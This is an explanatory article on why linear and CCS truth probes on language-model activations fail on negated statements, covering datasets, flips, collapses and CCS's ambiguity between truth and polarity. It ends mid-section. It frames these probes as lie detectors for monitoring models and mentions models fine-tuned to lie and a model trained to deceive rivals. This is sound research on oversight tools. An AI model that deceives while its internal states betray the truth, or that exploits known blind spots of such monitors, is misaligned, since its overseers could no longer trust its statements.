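# Why truth probes for language models fail on negated statements

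## What is a truth probe, and how does negation test it?

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from the internal state of a language model that has just processed it. The probe's only input is a list of numbers that the model computed on the way to predicting the next word. Researchers train the probe on statements whose truth they already know, such as "Paris is in France". These probes do well on simple facts, but many do badly on statements that contain "not". After training on affirmative statements only, they often do no better than chance on negated ones, or rank the false ones above the true ones.

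The main reason to want a truth probe is to detect lies. A model can output a falsehood because it learned a wrong fact, or while its internal state marks the claim as false, and the text looks the same in both cases. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts only the second case as a lie. It treats a model's "belief" as the stance that its default assistant persona states consistently when it has no incentive to lie.

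Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, see uses for lie detectors in auditing models, monitoring them and investigating incidents. Their weak hope is that a detector could be one auditing tool among several, for which a moderate signal is enough. Their strong hope is that it could support a claim like "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence. Current methods are far from that. On models fine-tuned to lie, the detectors they tried that used activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is the accuracy of random guessing.

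Negation matters for this purpose because many lies are denials. Suppose a model that handles payments writes "I did not send money to an outside account". A probe whose output reverses on negated statements would flag this denial as a lie if it were true and miss the lie if it were false.

There is good evidence that a model's internal state can contain information that its answers don't reflect. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave negated statements about cities and countries to six base models, which have had general training but no training as assistants. Linear probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in all six. But when asked to judge the same statements, two of the models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, almost always answered "False", and Apertus favoured "True" more for false statements than for true ones.

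### From a sentence to a vector

Nearly all of this work uses transformers, the standard design for language models. As Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, a transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "The city of Paris is in France." is about eight tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector from its current vector and those of the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to assign a probability to every possible next token.

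An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. An eight-token sentence therefore produces 256 activations, and a probe usually uses only one of them.

Researchers mostly use the activation over the last token, here the final full stop, because it can depend on the whole sentence. In these models, an activation can depend only on its own token and the ones before it. The activation over "Paris" can depend on "The city of" but not on "France", which comes later, so it cannot reflect whether the sentence is true.

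That argument shows only that the last token could encode whether the sentence is true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for evidence that it does. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by the unlabelled statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They then replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the statement true, ran the prompt again, and saved the activations. They reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time swapping in a single saved activation, and recorded how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE.

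Swapping activations mattered in three places: the city name, the end of the prompt where the answer forms, and the statement's last word and full stop. Marks and Tegmark think the activations at the end of the statement hold its truth value. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the pattern appeared for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish vocabulary.

The choice of layer matters far more than whether the probe reads activations over the last word or the full stop. Levinstein and Herrmann tried both positions and found little difference. Marks and Tegmark prefer the full stop because activations over the last word sometimes cluster by the word itself, so that all sentences ending in "China" group together whether or not they are true.

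### Fitting the probe

To fit a probe, a researcher runs a set of labelled statements through the model and stores the activation h of each one at the chosen token and layer. The most common probe is logistic regression, which converts the activation into a probability:

p(true) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a vector of the same length as the activation h, w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, b is a number that shifts the threshold, and σ maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. Fitting adjusts w and b so that the probabilities are high for the true statements and low for the false ones. Poulis and colleagues subtract the training set's average activation from every activation and then omit b.

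The difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe, needs no optimisation at all. It takes the average activation of the true statements and subtracts the average activation of the false ones:

θ = μ_true − μ_false

The probe scores a new statement as θ·h. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the true statements averaged (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1). Then θ would be (2, 0), and the probe would score every statement using only the first number in its activation.

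Researchers call the vector w or θ a "direction". It is an arrow in the space of all possible activations, and the probe measures how far along the arrow an activation lies, ignoring everything at right angles to it. Making the arrow longer changes how confident the scores look but not how they rank the statements, while pointing it the opposite way reverses the ranking. A "truth direction" is an arrow along which true statements lie further than false ones, at least on the data in question.

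The two recipes can give different arrows. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the model represents some other feature along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression then tilts w away from the truth direction in order to cancel the interference, which helps it classify but makes w a worse guess at where truth lies. The difference of means does not tilt. (There is also an unsupervised method, contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction from pairs of opposite statements without any labels.)

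### The negation test

A probe that scores well on the kind of statement it was trained on may be detecting truth, or something that correlates with truth in that data. To tell which, a researcher needs statements where the two differ. Levinstein and Herrmann start with negation because it is the simplest logical operation that makes a new statement from an old one. Anything that counts as a belief should also respect negation, since to hold a claim true is to hold its negation false. The test requires no new facts, because a model that has the information to judge "Paris is in France" can also judge "Paris is not in France", provided it combines the fact with the "not".

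The standard datasets are Marks and Tegmark's cities and neg_cities. For cities, they took a public list of world cities, kept those with more than 500,000 people in widely recognised countries, and dropped city-states and any city that shared its name with another on the list. They wrote one true and one false statement for each remaining city, 1,496 statements in all, using the template "The city of [city] is in [country]." They chose the false countries at random in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. Otherwise, sentences ending in "China" would have been true more often than not, and a probe could have scored well by detecting that word. For neg_cities, they inserted "not" into every statement, which reverses every label.

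The wording alone doesn't help separate true statements from false ones in either set. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers only on the statements' words and letter sequences. The classifiers reached 46% accuracy on cities and 45% on neg_cities, where guessing gives 50%. A probe that succeeds on these statements is therefore using something the language model added to the words.

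Together the datasets fill four cells:

| Statement | Polarity | Is it true? | Is its un-negated counterpart true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | affirmative | yes | yes |
| The city of Paris is in Australia. | affirmative | no | no |
| The city of Paris is not in Australia. | negated | yes | no |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | negated | no | yes |

A statement's polarity is whether it is affirmative or negated. Its un-negated counterpart is the same statement with any "not" removed, so an affirmative statement is its own counterpart.

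The last two columns match on the affirmative rows and differ on the negated ones. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The counterpart's truth value is then c = p × τ, which equals τ on affirmative data and −τ on negated data.

Affirmative data, however much there is, therefore cannot distinguish the truth of a statement from the truth of its counterpart. Suppose one researcher fits a probe to cities using the labels τ, and another fits one using the labels c. Because the labels are identical, both researchers run the same calculation on the same data and get the same probe. If one calls it a detector of true statements and the other calls it a detector of correct city-country pairs, cities contains no evidence that could show which of them is right. Marks and Tegmark suggest a simpler feature that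 would fit equally well, which they call "close association". For example, Beijing is closely associated with China whether or not the statement linking them contains "not".

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this situation perfect aliasing and studies it in a game where a model should tell a secret bit (a 0 or a 1) to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. The prescribed answer therefore always matches the true bit for allies and never matches it for rivals. Jayabahu compares this to negation, with the listener's role corresponding to a statement's polarity.

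### AUROC, flip and collapse

The usual measure of a probe's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

Here are three invented probes and their scores on four negated statements:

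| Negated statement | Is it true? | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is not in Australia. | yes | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Cairo is not in Japan. | yes | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Paris is not in France. | no | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Cairo is not in Egypt. | no | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| **AUROC** | | **1** | **0** | **0.5** |

Two true and two false statements make four pairs of one true and one false statement. Probe A ranks the true statement higher in all four pairs, and Probe B in none. Probe C ranks the two pairs with "Paris is not in Australia" correctly and the two with "Cairo is not in Japan" incorrectly. If all three probes had ranked affirmative statements well, Probe B's result would be a flip, meaning an AUROC well below chance on negated statements, and Probe C's would be a collapse, meaning an AUROC near chance.

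Four statements are far too few to judge a probe, since random scoring would produce a perfect reversal one time in six. With the 1,496 statements in neg_cities, random scoring would nearly always give a result within about 0.03 of 0.5.

Accuracy, the share of statements a probe labels correctly, can be misleading. Suppose Probe A had given the same four statements 0.99, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.91. The ranking is still perfect and the AUROC is still 1, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the probe labels all four true, so its accuracy is 50%. This can easily happen with negation, because a "not" may shift all the activations in the same way. So 50% accuracy need not mean the probe has stopped ranking true statements above false ones. Accuracy far below 50% on balanced data is stronger evidence of a ranking problem, because a shift cannot push the accuracy of correctly ranked scores below 50%.

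For the same reason, it helps to compute the AUROC separately for affirmative and negated statements. *Social Priors* (2026), which uses a truth probe on Qwen3-32B as a measuring tool, does this and reports 1.0 for both. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) counts any AUROC above 0.5 on negated statements as successful generalisation, a threshold low enough that it would miss some collapses.

If a probe has a high AUROC on both affirmative and negated statements, it is not just detecting whether the affirmative version of each statement is true. This does not quite establish that the probe detects truth. Marks and Tegmark concede that their statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed", and a probe can also pick up information that the model never uses.

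A flip suggests that the probe is tracking the negated statement's affirmative counterpart. For "Paris is not in France," the probe's direction follows whether Paris is in France, or whether "Paris" and "France" go together, and the "not" has no effect. The model may still represent the truth of negated statements. In Jayabahu's game, one model learned to deceive rivals every time. In its final layer, probes fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, while probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, though they also had more training data. The overlap in labels doesn't force a flip, since the ally-fitted probes for two other models in the same game scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. Reversing a flipped probe doesn't solve the problem, because the reversed probe would then fail on affirmative statements.

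A collapse is harder to interpret because it has several possible explanations. The direction may track a feature that is absent from negated statements. It may track polarity, which is the same for every negated statement and so cannot rank them. Or the probe may have picked up both the statement's truth and the truth of its affirmative counterpart, in proportions that cancel in negated statements, where the two are opposite.

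## What happens when a probe trained on affirmative statements meets negated ones?

Azaria and Mitchell built an early supervised truth probe in 2023. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. For example, "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion" is true, and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" is false. Very few of the statements contained a negation. They ran the statements through OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta, and trained probes on its activations.

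Levinstein and Herrmann describe the probe as a small neural network with four layers. The first three had 256, 128 and 64 units, and the last output a number between 0 and 1. Unlike logistic regression, such a network can use more than one direction.

Azaria and Mitchell trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. A probe that only learned which animals live in water would be no use on inventions, so success on a new topic suggests that the probe has found something more general. Their probes did fairly well on this test. But nearly all the statements in all six topics were affirmative, so the test couldn't distinguish a probe that tracks a statement's truth from one that tracks the truth of its un-negated counterpart.

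### From facts to negated facts

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe on LLaMA 30b, a later Meta model with 60 layers and 33 billion parameters. They added a seventh dataset, about capital cities, which overlaps heavily with the cities dataset. They read the activation over the last word of each statement at layers 60, 56 and 52. They chose late layers because they expected the model to process grammar and word meaning before truth. For each dataset and layer, they trained ten probes and kept the most accurate, which slightly inflates the scores.

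On held-out topics, accuracy ranged from 0.69 for elements at layer 52 to 0.97 for capitals, where the overlap helped.

They then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies to make two new datasets, NegFacts and NegCompanies. "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and its label changed from true to false. About half the statements in each new dataset were true. They trained probes on the six affirmative datasets other than Facts and tested them on NegFacts, so both the topic and the negation were new to the probes. For NegCompanies, they left Companies out of the training data instead.

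| Layer | Facts | NegFacts | Companies | NegCompanies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.722 | 0.555 |
| 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.766 | 0.460 |
| 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.742 | 0.431 |

Five of the six results on negated statements are worse than guessing.

If the "not" had no effect on a probe's output, the probe would classify every negated statement the same way as its affirmative counterpart, and would be wrong wherever it had been right before. A probe with an accuracy of 0.81 to 0.83 on Facts would then score only 0.17 to 0.19 on NegFacts, assuming the statements that Levinstein and Herrmann negated were typical. The actual scores lie between that range and chance, and are about what one would get if the "not" reversed the probe's classification of a third of the statements and had no effect on the rest.

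All three NegFacts results look like partial flips. The NegCompanies results look more like collapses. That dataset has 550 statements, so random guessing would usually score within about 0.04 of 0.5. The layer 56 result falls inside that range, and the other two fall just outside it, one above and one below.

This sorting is provisional because Levinstein and Herrmann report accuracy, not AUROC. If adding "not" shifted all of a probe's scores, the threshold would be in the wrong place, and some of the apparent collapses on NegCompanies could be flips or even successes. A shift alone wouldn't explain accuracies as low as those on NegFacts.

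Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that goes along with truth in the training topics but not elsewhere. They list several candidates, starting with "true and contains no negation". That one fits only part of their data. A detector of that property would give every negated statement a low score and get half of them right, roughly as happened with NegCompanies. It wouldn't do worse than guessing, as the probes did on NegFacts. (Adding some negated statements to the training data helped, but accuracy on the negated test sets still never went above 0.63.)

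### The same failure on simpler statements

Marks and Tegmark thought these statements were sometimes confusing, so they built simpler ones. Besides cities and neg_cities, they wrote 354 statements like "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (which is false) and 354 negated versions with "does not mean". They also made two datasets of number comparisons, each with 1,980 statements. One uses "larger", as in "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", and the other uses "smaller".

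In tests on activations from layer 13 of LLaMA-13B, probes trained on statements about cities (cities) did poorly on their negations (neg_cities), and probes trained on "larger than" did poorly on "smaller than". Changing the topic reduced accuracy much less. Probes trained only on number comparisons reached at least 92% accuracy on statements about Spanish translations, even though the two datasets share almost no words.

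For each dataset, Marks and Tegmark also looked at the direction that runs from the false statements to the true ones. The directions for cities and neg_cities were roughly at right angles, while those for "larger than" and "smaller than" pointed in roughly opposite directions. These angles largely determine how a difference-of-means probe will do. Let θ be the difference of means for the affirmative statements and θ′ the difference of means for the negated ones. When the affirmative probe scores the negated statements, the gap between the average scores of the true and the false ones is

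θ·θ′ = |θ| |θ′| cos(angle between θ and θ′)

The result depends on the angle between the probe's direction and the direction that separates true from false negated statements. If the two are at right angles, their cosine is 0, true and false statements get the same average score, and the probe collapses. If they are opposite, the cosine is −1, false statements score higher, and the probe flips. A cosine between 0 and 1 gives partial success, and one between −1 and 0 gives a partial flip.

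In the earlier difference-of-means example, activations had two entries and the affirmative statements gave θ = (2, 0). Suppose that true negated statements average (1, 3) and false ones average (1, 1). Their difference is θ′ = (0, 2), so θ·θ′ = 0. The affirmative probe uses only the first entry, which averages 1 in both groups, so true and false negated statements both have an average score of 2. A probe fitted to the negated statements would use the second entry and could separate them well.

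The number comparisons matter because they contain no "not". A statement whose first number is larger is true in the "larger than" dataset and false in the "smaller than" dataset. A probe that learned to compare the two numbers but ignored the word between them would label every statement correctly in the first dataset and incorrectly in the second. The same failure can happen with "not", but it only requires the probe to rely on a feature whose correlation with truth reverses between training and test.

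Marks and Tegmark later compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that truth probes transferred better in the larger models. In the largest model, the probes often did well on negated statements too.

### Simpler explanations

If a model lacks the relevant facts, that could explain why a probe's accuracy falls to chance on negated statements. It can't explain accuracy well below chance, because a probe needs information about the facts to be wrong so consistently.

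Laubrock provides a more direct check, using two of the base models described earlier, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. When asked about affirmative statements on cities and countries, both models ranked the true ones above the false ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.999. Laubrock then fitted a probe to the affirmative statements in each model and applied it to the negated ones. The probes' d′, which measures how far apart the scores of true and false statements are in standard deviations, was −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus, equivalent to AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16. The negative values mean that false statements tended to score higher than true ones, a clear flip on facts that both models had learned.

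Wrong labels are a more reasonable worry, at least for the early datasets, but they would lower a good probe's accuracy about as much on Facts as on NegFacts. Levinstein and Herrmann themselves point to the statement in Facts that humans have five senses, which isn't clearly true. Negating a mislabeled statement and reversing its label carries the mistake over to NegFacts.

Negating statements could also introduce label errors. For example, "Some metals are liquid at room temperature" and "Some metals are not liquid at room temperature" are both true. If someone had reversed the label automatically, a correct answer to the second would count as a mistake. But about 70% of the labels in NegFacts would have to be wrong for this to lower a probe's score from 0.82 to 0.37. Label errors are an even less plausible explanation for the results on Marks and Tegmark's data. "The city of Paris is not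 in France" is hardly ambiguous, and Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand and removed the ambiguous words.

The type of probe doesn't seem to explain the failures either. Levinstein and Herrmann used a small neural network, while Marks and Tegmark used logistic regression and differences of means. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* compares those three types on the same data with a fourth, a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Each probe was trained on affirmative statements from one of six topics and tested on their negated versions. In Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the probes failed on every topic, even though any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a pass. In the most capable model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, all four types passed on all six topics.

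The paper that made this comparison takes the result as evidence against Levinstein and Herrmann, reading them as blaming the probing method, and attributes the inconsistency to the language model instead. The two positions are mostly compatible. The probes in the weaker models do seem to have learned something other than truth, as Levinstein and Herrmann concluded, and the results for the stronger models show that the same training recipe can find a direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements when the model has one that is prominent enough. However, the standard was so lenient that the probes in the strongest model may have passed on all six topics without being accurate.

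### Can the models process "not"?

The remaining explanation is that the models don't take the "not" into account, which would leave nothing for a probe to find. There is some evidence for this. When Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-13B the words "China is not a country in", the model's top prediction for the next word was "Asia". But the model was predicting likely text rather than judging truth, and a true ending may be unlikely because people seldom write sentences like "China is not a country in Europe".

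Models do represent whether a statement is negated. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) studied multilingual models and found that probes on the middle layers identified a statement's polarity with perfect accuracy at both token positions examined. Most of these probes also worked well in languages they had not been trained on. But detecting a "not" is easier than working out how it affects the truth of the sentence. A model could represent "this sentence is negated" and "Paris is in France" separately without ever combining them.

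Training a probe directly on negated statements gives better evidence on this question. Laubrock got perfect results with such probes in all six base models, including the two where probes trained on affirmative statements flipped. Marks and Tegmark likewise found that true and false statements separate clearly within each of their simple datasets, including the negated ones.

Although they have thousands of adjustable weights, simple probes evidently can't extract truth from a model's activations unless training has put the relevant information there. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* includes a control that tests this, though on affirmative statements about animals. The researchers replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained the same four types of probe on the resulting activations. The AUROCs fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

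The information needed to rank negated statements is therefore present in these models, and the affirmative probes fail because they misread it. Laubrock goes further and concludes that the models have combined the fact with the negation. The direct probes alone can't show that. In a dataset with only negated statements, a statement is true exactly when its affirmative counterpart is false. A probe could detect whether the city and country belong together, reverse the sign and get every answer right, even if the "not" had no effect on the activations.

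The models' own answers are better evidence, because nobody has fitted them to the labels of the negated statements. Two of the six base models, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B, ranked the negated statements perfectly when asked about them, so they must have combined the fact with the "not". But Laubrock doesn't report how affirmative probes transfer in those two models.

OLMo 2's answers ranked the negated statements only moderately well, with a d′ of 0.80, or an AUROC of about 0.71. That is still above chance, while the affirmative probe in the same model was far below it, with an AUROC of about 0.18. The "not" was affecting the model's answers in the right direction, but the probe's scores did not reflect that effect.

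The objection still partly holds for the Apertus base model, whose answers were also reversed (an AUROC of about 0.27). The model had the facts, but neither its answers nor the probes show that it correctly processed how "not" changes whether a statement is true.

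## Can contrast-consistent search tell truth from negation?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) seems to avoid the ambiguity of affirmative data because it trains a probe on pairs of opposite claims, so negation is part of the training. It also needs no truth labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to find out what a model has learned even where people can't supply correct answers. They reasoned that a claim and its negation can't both be true, and that few other features share this structure.

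The method turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair of inputs, x⁺ and x⁻. For "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ ends in "Yes" and x⁻ ends in "No". Exactly one of the two is true, but the researcher needn't know which. The model processes both, and the researcher stores the activation at the last token of each, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

The two activations differ in two obvious ways: one input ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. Burns and colleagues wanted the probe to find the second difference, so they tried to remove the first. They computed the average activation of all the "Yes" inputs, μ⁺, and subtracted it from each of them, then did the same for the "No" inputs:

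φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

If "Yes" shifts every activation by the same amount, this normalisation removes the shift. Truth survives it, because some "Yes" inputs are true and others are false. (They also rescaled the activations, which mattered less.)

The probe has the same form as logistic regression, p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b). Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

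consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would achieve that without learning anything, so the confidence loss pushes at least one of the two outputs towards 0.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
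| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

To answer a question, the trained probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and checks whether the result is above 0.5. But the first two rows of the table have the same loss, so training doesn't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both readings and kept the higher accuracy. With this scoring, a CCS probe can't score below 50%, so a score slightly above 50% is weak evidence that it detects truth. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false model outputs, still includes CCS as a baseline and uses labels only to choose between the two readings.

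On ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS also stayed accurate when the prompt began with a series of absurd answers. In UnifiedQA, this prefix cut the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

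### Two ways to build a pair

In all of these experiments, Burns and colleagues made pairs by adding an answer to a question or a label to a text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Another way to make pairs is to insert "not" into a statement, as in "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

Pairs made by adding an answer test something different from pairs made by inserting "not". An added answer comes at the end of the input, where the probe reads. An inserted "not" comes earlier, and both sentences end in the same word, so the probe depends on what the model has carried forward to that word. An answer can also be added to either an affirmative or a negated statement, so "Yes" can follow "Paris is in France" or "Paris is not in France".

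Success with added answers is therefore weak evidence that CCS can handle a "not" inside a statement. For example, Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, got 99% accuracy with CCS on the cities dataset in Llama-2-7b. But they describe the last two tokens of their inputs as an answer and a full stop, which suggests that the two inputs in each pair differed in the answer.

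### A probe for the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS by pairing statements from Facts and Companies with their negations in NegFacts and NegCompanies, which insert a "not". They read activations from the same late layers of LLaMA 30b as before. The probes consistently reached a low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
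|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 0.009 | 0.552 | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 0.568 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 0.502 | 0.389 | 0.601 |

About half of the affirmative statements and half of the negated ones are true, so a good truth probe would average about 0.5 on both groups. The probe at layer 56 instead gave nearly every affirmative statement an output close to 1 and nearly every negated one an output close to 0. It had learned to detect "not", and the probe at layer 60 had learned much the same thing.

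Such a probe picks the affirmative statement as the true one in almost every pair. Its accuracy is therefore roughly the share of pairs in which the affirmative statement is true or the share in which it is false, whichever is larger. The accuracy of 0.568 at layer 56 could come entirely from a slight imbalance between true and false affirmative statements in the data.

The probe at layer 52 had a low loss, which means that it usually gave the two members of a pair confident, opposite outputs. It didn't sort them by polarity, and its accuracy of 0.502 rules out that it sorted them by truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found that some probes learned features unrelated to truth, but they didn't identify those features.

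### Why normalisation may have failed

Normalisation should have prevented the result at layers 60 and 56. Levinstein and Herrmann subtracted each class's mean and divided by its standard deviation, but this didn't work. They suspect that a more sophisticated version would do better, but they don't explain why theirs failed. The type of probe may explain the failure, though they did not test this.

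Subtracting the class means gives affirmative and negated statements the same average score under a linear probe. The average of θ·φ̃(x) is zero in each class, so the average score is b before σ converts the scores to probabilities. The probe could still put nearly all affirmative statements near 1 and nearly all negated ones near 0, but only if there were extreme outliers. If b were 0 and 99% of the affirmative statements scored +5, the remaining 1% would have to average −495.

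The probe in the table wasn't linear, however. It had a hidden layer of 100 units, which lets a probe use differences between the classes other than their means. Suppose that one entry of the activation is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and that another is +1 if the un-negated counterpart is true and −1 if it is false:

| Statement | First entry (truth) | Second entry (counterpart's truth) | Size of the sum |
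|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Australia. | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Paris is not in Australia. | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Within each polarity, both entries have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so normalisation changes nothing. No linear probe can separate the affirmative rows from the negated ones, but a probe with a hidden layer can do so by taking the absolute value of the two entries' sum.

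The example is artificial, but real activations may well resemble it. Supervised probes flip on negated statements, which suggests that activations carry information about the counterpart's truth. The leading explanation of these flips is that activations carry both signals.

However, Levinstein and Herrmann tried a variety of methods and settings, and reported this probe because the outcomes were all similar. If some of the other probes were linear and also detected "not", the hidden layer can't be the whole explanation. Outliers might then matter after all, or the means might have come from different statements than those used to score the probe.

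### Many features are consistent

Better normalisation would remove one wrong solution, but the losses allow many others. On pairs with an inserted "not", any signal that reverses between the two members satisfies the consistency loss. Here are the outputs of three ideal probes on two pairs:

| Signal | Paris is in France. | Paris is not in France. | Paris is in Australia. | Paris is not in Australia. | Each pair sums to 1? |
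|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Polarity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Counterpart's truth | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

A probe for truth and a probe for polarity both have a total loss of zero. A probe for the counterpart's truth has a loss of 2 on the first pair and 1 on the second, whereas always outputting 0.5 would give a loss of only 0.25 on each. The earlier formula c = p × τ, where c is the counterpart's truth, p is polarity and τ is truth, shows why. Inserting "not" reverses both p and τ, so c is the same for both statements in a pair.

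CCS has an advantage over supervised training on affirmative statements, which can't distinguish a statement's truth from that of its affirmative counterpart. On these pairs, CCS strongly penalises a probe that tracks the counterpart's truth. But it introduces an ambiguity between truth and polarity, which can't arise with affirmative data alone because every statement has the same polarity.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no requirement of logical coherence can single out truth. One counterexample is the property "true and commonly believed". The probability that a statement has this property and the probability that it doesn't must add up to 1, just as they do for truth. A probe that assigned the first probability to a statement and the second to its negation would be perfectly consistent. Requiring the probe to satisfy the other axioms of probability as well would exclude some properties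 but leave many.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove a more general result. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q, and define a probe by p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). Its losses are

consistency loss = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0

The second line holds because one of h(q) and 1 − h(q) is always 0. The rule h could be the correct answer, a coin toss for each question, or 1 every time. On pairs with an inserted "not", the rule that is always 1 is a polarity detector. With 550 pairs there are 2⁵⁵⁰ such rules, and all have the lowest possible loss.

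A second theorem covers probes whose outputs aren't exactly 0 or 1. Any trained probe can be made to follow any rule by replacing both outputs, p(x⁺) and p(x⁻), with 1 minus their value for each question where the probe and the rule disagree. The consistency loss is unchanged because the sum of the two outputs stays the same distance from 1. To keep the confidence loss unchanged too, Farquhar and colleagues had to correct an asymmetry in the original formula, which counts outputs near 0 as confident but not outputs near 1.

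The theorems show that these probes exist in principle, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training would find them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Requiring the probe to be linear may do little to rule them out when the dataset is small. Schouten and Bloem point out that there are often fewer training examples than numbers in an activation. In that case a linear probe can usually reproduce almost any rule on its training pairs, although an arbitrary rule wouldn't carry over to new ones.

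### Prominence decides

Since the loss doesn't favor any of these features, something else must determine which one CCS finds. To investigate, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to film reviews and ran CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In one experiment, they added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to about 50%. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

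In a more realistic experiment, each prompt said whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes could simply be detecting whether the label at the end matches the word attributed to Alice, rather than representing anyone's opinion.

Simpler methods that ignore consistency made similar mistakes. One takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Its predictions agreed with those of CCS more often than the two methods' accuracies alone would explain. Burns and colleagues had already found that this method was nearly as accurate as CCS on their own data, averaging 70.1%.

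Schouten and Bloem traced this to the confidence loss, which favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. On cities, probes averaged 98% accuracy when trained with only the confidence loss and 70% with only the consistency loss. The consistency loss, which is the part of CCS that concerns negation, therefore contributes less than the method's name suggests. CCS works when truth is the most prominent difference left between the members of a pair. The results at layers 60 and 56 fit the idea that other differences are often more prominent when one member has an inserted "not".

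### Attempts at repair

If prominent distractions are the problem, one remedy is to remove them before training. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) average the two activations in each pair, which keeps what they share and cancels what differs. They then cluster pairs with similar averages and apply the usual normalisation separately within each cluster.

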